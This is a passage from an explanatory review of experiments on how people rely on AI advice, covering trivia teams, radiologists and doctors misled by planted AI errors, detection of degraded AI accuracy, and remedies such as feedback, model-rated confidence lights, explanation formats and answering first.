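Some teams do gain from working together. In the trivia tournaments studied by Gor and colleagues, 23 experienced players formed teams, and each team picked two AIs from a pool of 16 for every game. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw the AIs' answers and then gave a final one:

| Who answered | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the AIs' answers | 42.8% |
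| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever of the two AIs was right, if either was | 77.6% |
| Players after seeing the AIs' answers | 81.7% |

The teams did better than someone who always knew which of their two AIs to trust. In 5.5% of cases, they found the right answer when neither the players nor the AIs had given it at first.

The players seem to have succeeded mainly because they could tell when they didn't know the answer. About half the time, they had no answer or little confidence in their own, and in 96.3% of those cases they adopted an AI's answer. When their own first answer was right, they kept it 98% of the time. They also improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, the rate at which players picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

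Conditions were unusually favourable, though. The question writers had aimed for questions that people and AIs would find hard in different cases. The AIs' accuracy also ranged from 30% to 80%, and a team that could have used the best one for every question might have done almost as well by copying its answers. The AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the players would probably have less to add to a current model.

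### Whether the experiments are fair to people

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, object that most experiments of this kind can't show that people decide badly. A decision is bad only if the person could have worked out a better one from the information they had. Working out a better one requires knowing the options, how the researchers will score the choices, and how the AI's advice relates to the truth.

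In one of their examples, an imaginary experiment, people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts which flights will be late, and participants learn that it is right 80% of the time, but not how common delays are. If the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, its warnings are right 80% of the time when half of all flights are late, but only 31% of the time when one in ten is. Without knowing how common delays are, participants can't know whether to heed a warning, so it would be unfair to accuse them of over-reliance when they heed a wrong one.

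Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of these gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment, and only seven did so in every version. At least 14 studies paid participants the same amount whatever they answered. Some told participants the AI's accuracy in earlier tests, then showed them cases in which its accuracy was different.

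This objection doesn't remove the shortfall. If a team gets 850 cases right and its AI gets 900, the AI did better, whoever is to blame. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show whether access to an AI raises accuracy, even if participants know very little about it. An employer choosing between a team and an AI needs to know their scores and whether the experiment resembles the real work.

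The objection undermines the claim that the shortfall proves people irrational. Suppose the person in the running example doesn't know how accurate they or the AI are. If both seem equally reliable, siding with the AI in a random half of the disagreements is as reasonable as any other policy, although it gets only 850 cases right. The same caution applies to Guo and colleagues' method. Their rational decision-maker knows how often the AI is wrong when it is less confident. A participant who never had a chance to learn this will show a large discrimination loss even if they reasoned correctly.

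People often lack this information outside the laboratory too. Most chatbot users have never seen an error rate for their kind of question, so an experiment that withholds it may be quite a realistic test of their performance. If so, the shortfall is a reason to give people better information, for example from an audit of their own cases.

Missing information probably isn't the whole explanation. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists how well the AI had performed, explained that it used only the X-ray, showed them its output for 50 example patients and made them pass a comprehension test. The AI's help still didn't improve their accuracy on average. But they may not have known how closely the AI's errors matched their own, which they needed to know to combine the AI's estimates with their own correctly. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or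 reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works.

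## Helping people rely on the right answers

The losses in the previous section came from following the AI too often or too rarely, and from following it in the wrong cases. Changing how often people follow the AI may not help them choose the right cases, and vice versa. Good AIs make few errors, so researchers who want to see how people handle wrong advice usually insert errors deliberately.

### Planted errors

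In an early experiment of this kind, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong:

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
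|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The third column looks like a severe case of *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions. The two less experienced groups accepted most of the wrong suggestions, but they also rejected about a fifth of the right ones. The last column follows from the other two and shows the combined effect. Because 70% of the suggestions were right, both groups would have scored higher by copying all of them, including the 12 wrong ones.

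The radiologists in the experiment saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so we can't tell how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without an AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI but only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% with or without the AI. Each of these percentages comes from just 30 readings.

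People may accept a wrong answer because they consider it and believe it, or because they stop looking. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study that points to the second explanation. When the AI missed a cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancer less often and for less time.

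Chatbots can also mislead doctors, even those trained to use AI critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

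Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations for three patients scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from those three patients, scores for them were about 28 points lower on average.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this result shows the effect of bad information, not a special bias towards machines. They have a point, because the trial didn't test whether doctors would have done just as badly with the same errors from a textbook or a colleague. It also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none. The two explanations call for different remedies. Warning doctors about machines would help if they trust machines too much, but not if they can't tell that the information is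 wrong.

The size of the effect in ordinary practice is also uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The AIs in these experiments were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

### Noticing that an AI has got worse

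A reliable AI may become less accurate, for example after a change in the patients or a technical fault. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice. The researchers asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, its accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% for each following set of ten.

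Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were less accurate than the AI while it was reliable. Later they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it. Only 12.5% reported the AI's decline unprompted, and only 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

The decline was unusually steep. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so the results there have two possible causes. Nobody told the participants the right answers, which made the errors harder to notice.

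But they could have noticed how often they disagreed with the AI. In the running example, the person and the AI disagree in 22% of cases. If the AI started getting every yes-or-no question wrong, the two would disagree whenever the person was right, which is 80% of the time. In a block of ten cases, that means about eight disagreements instead of two.

A rise in disagreements doesn't show whether the person or the AI has got worse, and participants seem to have blamed themselves. Half of them answered before seeing the AI's answer, and their confidence in these first answers fell during the experiment, although their accuracy stayed about the same. Someone who believes that the AI is 96% accurate may well conclude from a run of disagreements that their own answers have got worse. A hospital could avoid this mistake by pooling the disagreements of all its doctors, who are unlikely to all get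 worse at the same time. This would usefully supplement regular audits, because it doesn't require anyone to establish the right answers.

Seeing the outcomes doesn't guarantee that people will notice, either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. For each patient, the doctors saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it.

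At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers took the right rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates:

| Experiment | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Right rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
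| Drug is useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the labels produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. Doctors gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. The treatment rates in the table imply recovery rates of about 65% for this group and 48% for the others. Patients who received the drug recovered equally often in both groups, so the labels were wrong, but a doctor could see this only by comparing treated patients separately.

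This can't explain the second experiment, in which both groups recovered 70% of the time whatever the doctors did. Some doctors may have given high ratings because they thought the question was what percentage of treated patients recover, to which 70 would be a sensible answer. But that percentage was the same for both groups, and the doctors still rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients with the better label.

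Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable for an unfamiliar disease, especially if the doctors assumed that somebody had validated the system. That could justify following the labels at first. It is a weaker justification for the doctors' ratings of the drug, because they had just seen its results in 60 patients.

### What a remedy has to change

In experiments with planted errors, it is tempting to judge a remedy by how many wrong answers people still accept. Suppose the person in the running example starts by following the AI in a random half of the 220 disagreements. Three remedies might change this in different ways:

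| | AI's right answers followed (of 160) | AI's wrong answers followed (of 60) | Reliance level | Right answers (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 80 | 30 | 50% | 850 |
| The person becomes more sceptical | 48 | 18 | 30% | 830 |
| The person becomes more trusting | 128 | 48 | 80% | 880 |
| The person learns which answers to doubt | 96 | 14 | 50% | 882 |

Scepticism cuts the number of wrong answers the person follows from 30 to 18, so it looks like a success in an experiment that counts only those. But it also makes them reject 32 more right answers, so they get 20 fewer right overall. Trusting the AI more makes them follow more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones. Both remedies change only how often the person follows the AI, so whether they help depends on how good the AI is.

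The last remedy leaves the reliance level at 50% and still raises the total by 32. In the previous section's terms, it reduces discrimination loss rather than reliance loss. Researchers can distinguish it from the other remedies only if they report both how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

The effect of more scepticism also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a researcher plants errors in half of the answers, a participant who disagrees with the AI is probably right more often than the AI, and more scepticism will raise their score. It could lower accuracy in a hospital where the AI is wrong 10% of the time.

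### Feedback

Telling people the right answer after each case could teach them how often the AI is right, which would improve their reliance level. It could also teach them which kinds of answers tend to be wrong.

Few experiments give people this chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical experiment had one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on outcomes. Only ten of the 74 gave feedback to any participants. Berger and colleagues compared the teams' results with those of the better of the human or the AI alone:

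| Participants received | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether to believe them. Someone who repeatedly sees that the AI is wrong when its explanation ignores part of the question will eventually learn to check for such omissions.

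The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 of the review's 370 comparisons involved both explanations and feedback, and the interval for them includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The pattern still held when the researchers adjusted, one at a time, for the other features Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded.

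Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with data on individual cases. Over time, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI if they had informative signals, but not otherwise. This fits the trivia tournaments, where teams had plenty of clues in the explanations and got much better at choosing between two AIs. It only partly fits the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, because the doctors had immediate feedback but no clue other than a meaningless label.

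Even good feedback may teach people very little in 30 cases. In the running example, 30 cases contain about seven disagreements, and the person has met the loan applicant in fewer than two of them. Two cases are too few to learn that they should override the AI when they have met the applicant. After 1,000 cases, the person has disagreed with the AI about 56 applicants they had met and been right about 40 of them (71%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 59% to 82%). By then they have good reason to trust their own judgment over the AI's when they have met the applicant.

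A bank with 20 loan officers could collect that evidence 20 times as fast by pooling their records and telling everyone the result. The rule might not suit officers who are worse at judging people they have met, though. Pooled records would also help when feedback comes late. If a borrower defaults after two years, the loan officer may not remember why they disagreed with the AI, but a written record would show the reason.

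Feedback can mislead people when it covers only some cases. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If loan officers reject everyone the AI warns about, they can't discover that some of its warnings are wrong. Similarly, doctors who give a drug to nearly all "highly sensitive" patients learn little about how those patients do without it.

### Ratings from other models

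A system can flag doubtful answers so that people don't have to learn to recognize them. The research group that ran the trial with AI-trained doctors tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six patient descriptions and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating averaged scores from three language models from different families.

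Doctors with this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the researchers assigned the information at random and the doctors were free to ignore both the advice and the ratings.

A benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can change only how often doctors follow the AI, whereas the traffic light varies by case and can help them choose when to follow it. The trial tested both together, so it can't show which helped. The score also combines cases with sound and flawed recommendations, so some of the gain may have come from doctors being more sceptical in general, which raises the score when half of the advice is wrong.

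The study may also have been an easier test of the traffic light than real use would be. The researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice that other models have no particular reason to make. But models tend to share the mistakes they make on their own, so the traffic light might show green for some of the worst ones.

A red light is also weaker evidence of an error when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights would mark wrong recommendations. In the 1,000 cases of the running example, the light would turn red for 80 wrong recommendations and 90 right ones, so only 47% of red lights would mark wrong ones. Doctors who got used to false alarms might start to ignore the light. A red light is still a good reason to check a recommendation, but not to reject it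 without checking.

### Explanations

Explanations can help people decide when to rely on an AI if those for wrong answers are less convincing than those for right ones, or if the explanations make answers easier to check, as the highlighted paths did in the maze experiments. Explanations that sound equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong will only make people follow the AI more often.

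The effect of an AI's explanation seems to depend on who reads it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors, who diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. Explanations written by a language model had the largest effects on the public. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, they raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong.

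So these explanations seem to have worked on the public mostly by persuasion. If both figures are in percentage points, people still gain on average as long as the AI is right more than 62% of the time (21 / 34). If it is right 90% of the time, they would gain nearly ten points on average. But people who follow an explanation because it is persuasive are no better protected against the AI's errors, and a doctor may find it harder to convince them afterwards.

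Specialists may benefit less. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions using an AI's predictions, both with and without explanations. The explanations raised their average accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) from 79.9% to 82.7%. However, while 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse.

The format of an explanation can matter as much as whether there is one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis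 with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | AI's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges show how the rates varied depending on whether the explanation itself was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

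The list did worst at helping radiologists choose when to rely on the AI. When its first diagnosis was wrong, they still gave that diagnosis most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. Prediction sets could have the same problem, though GPT-4's lists always had five entries and came with no coverage guarantee, so they couldn't show how unsure the AI was.

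Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors. The table supports this in comparison with the list, but not with a bare diagnosis, because radiologists given step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those given a bare diagnosis. They did better than the bare-diagnosis group partly because they followed right advice somewhat more often and partly because GPT-4 gave them more right answers. An analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the AI's output still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but it made no significant difference on the patients for whom GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. GPT-4 alone outperformed all the groups, so even the best format didn't produce complementarity.

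### Answering first

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This keeps the AI's answer from influencing their first impression. It should also help if part of the problem is that people stop looking once they see the AI's answer.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether it helps people to answer before they see the AI's answer. In the skin study, Columbia DBMI reports, both doctors and members of the public deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first, and language-model explanations shown first had an especially strong effect on the doctors. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, answering first did not improve performance overall. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, participants who had answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted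 a benefit from answering first, but the gap may be chance, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely.

Those participants had given better answers before they saw the AI's advice, and then changed some of them. Answering first can keep the advice from influencing a person's initial answer, but it doesn't protect their final answer. Someone who thinks the AI is 96% accurate still has a good reason to switch, however carefully they listened to the recording.

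When answering before seeing the AI's advice changes people's behaviour, it seems mostly to make them follow the AI less. That is useful if they follow it too much. In the arrest-prediction experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, it brought people's overall reliance closer to the right level but did not make them better at choosing when to rely on the AI. With a very good AI, answering first could easily do harm. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy considerably if given before the doctors formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all if given later.

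Having doctors answer before they see the AI's answer also keeps them in practice and records both answers for the same case. A hospital could get these benefits by asking for a first answer in only one case in ten, chosen at random, which would save most of the extra time.

### Training and experience

A course on AI could teach people how often AI errs and what its errors look like, or it could simply teach them to be careful. In the first trial with doctors trained in AI, planted errors still misled participants after 20 hours of training. The training may still have helped, because the trial didn't include untrained doctors, who might have done worse.

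General warnings are unlikely to be enough because they don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. At best, they correct how much people rely on the AI overall. Attitudes toward AI may not matter much either. Vinas and colleagues expected doctors who were more positive about AI to treat more patients in line with its labels, but found no clear relationship in their first experiment.

Knowledge of the subject looks more promising. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many of the errors planted in AI advice on mammograms as inexperienced ones did, and both groups accepted about as many of the right suggestions. So experience seems to have helped them tell wrong suggestions from right ones, rather than just making them reject more. In the skin study, medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Lead author Orson Xu told MIT IMES that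 the people who could gain most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead.

These comparisons are between people who differ in many ways, and a beginner can't quickly gain 20 years of experience. Teaching people the AI's particular weaknesses might be faster. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance in a control task. A training course could use an audit to find these weaknesses. The AI in the running example makes 68 of its 100 errors in the 200 unusual cases, so a trainer could teach people more about its errors with 30 of those cases, shown with the right answers, than with several hundred ordinary ones. The trainer would also have to explain that these cases are a selection, or people would conclude that the AI is wrong a third of the time overall.
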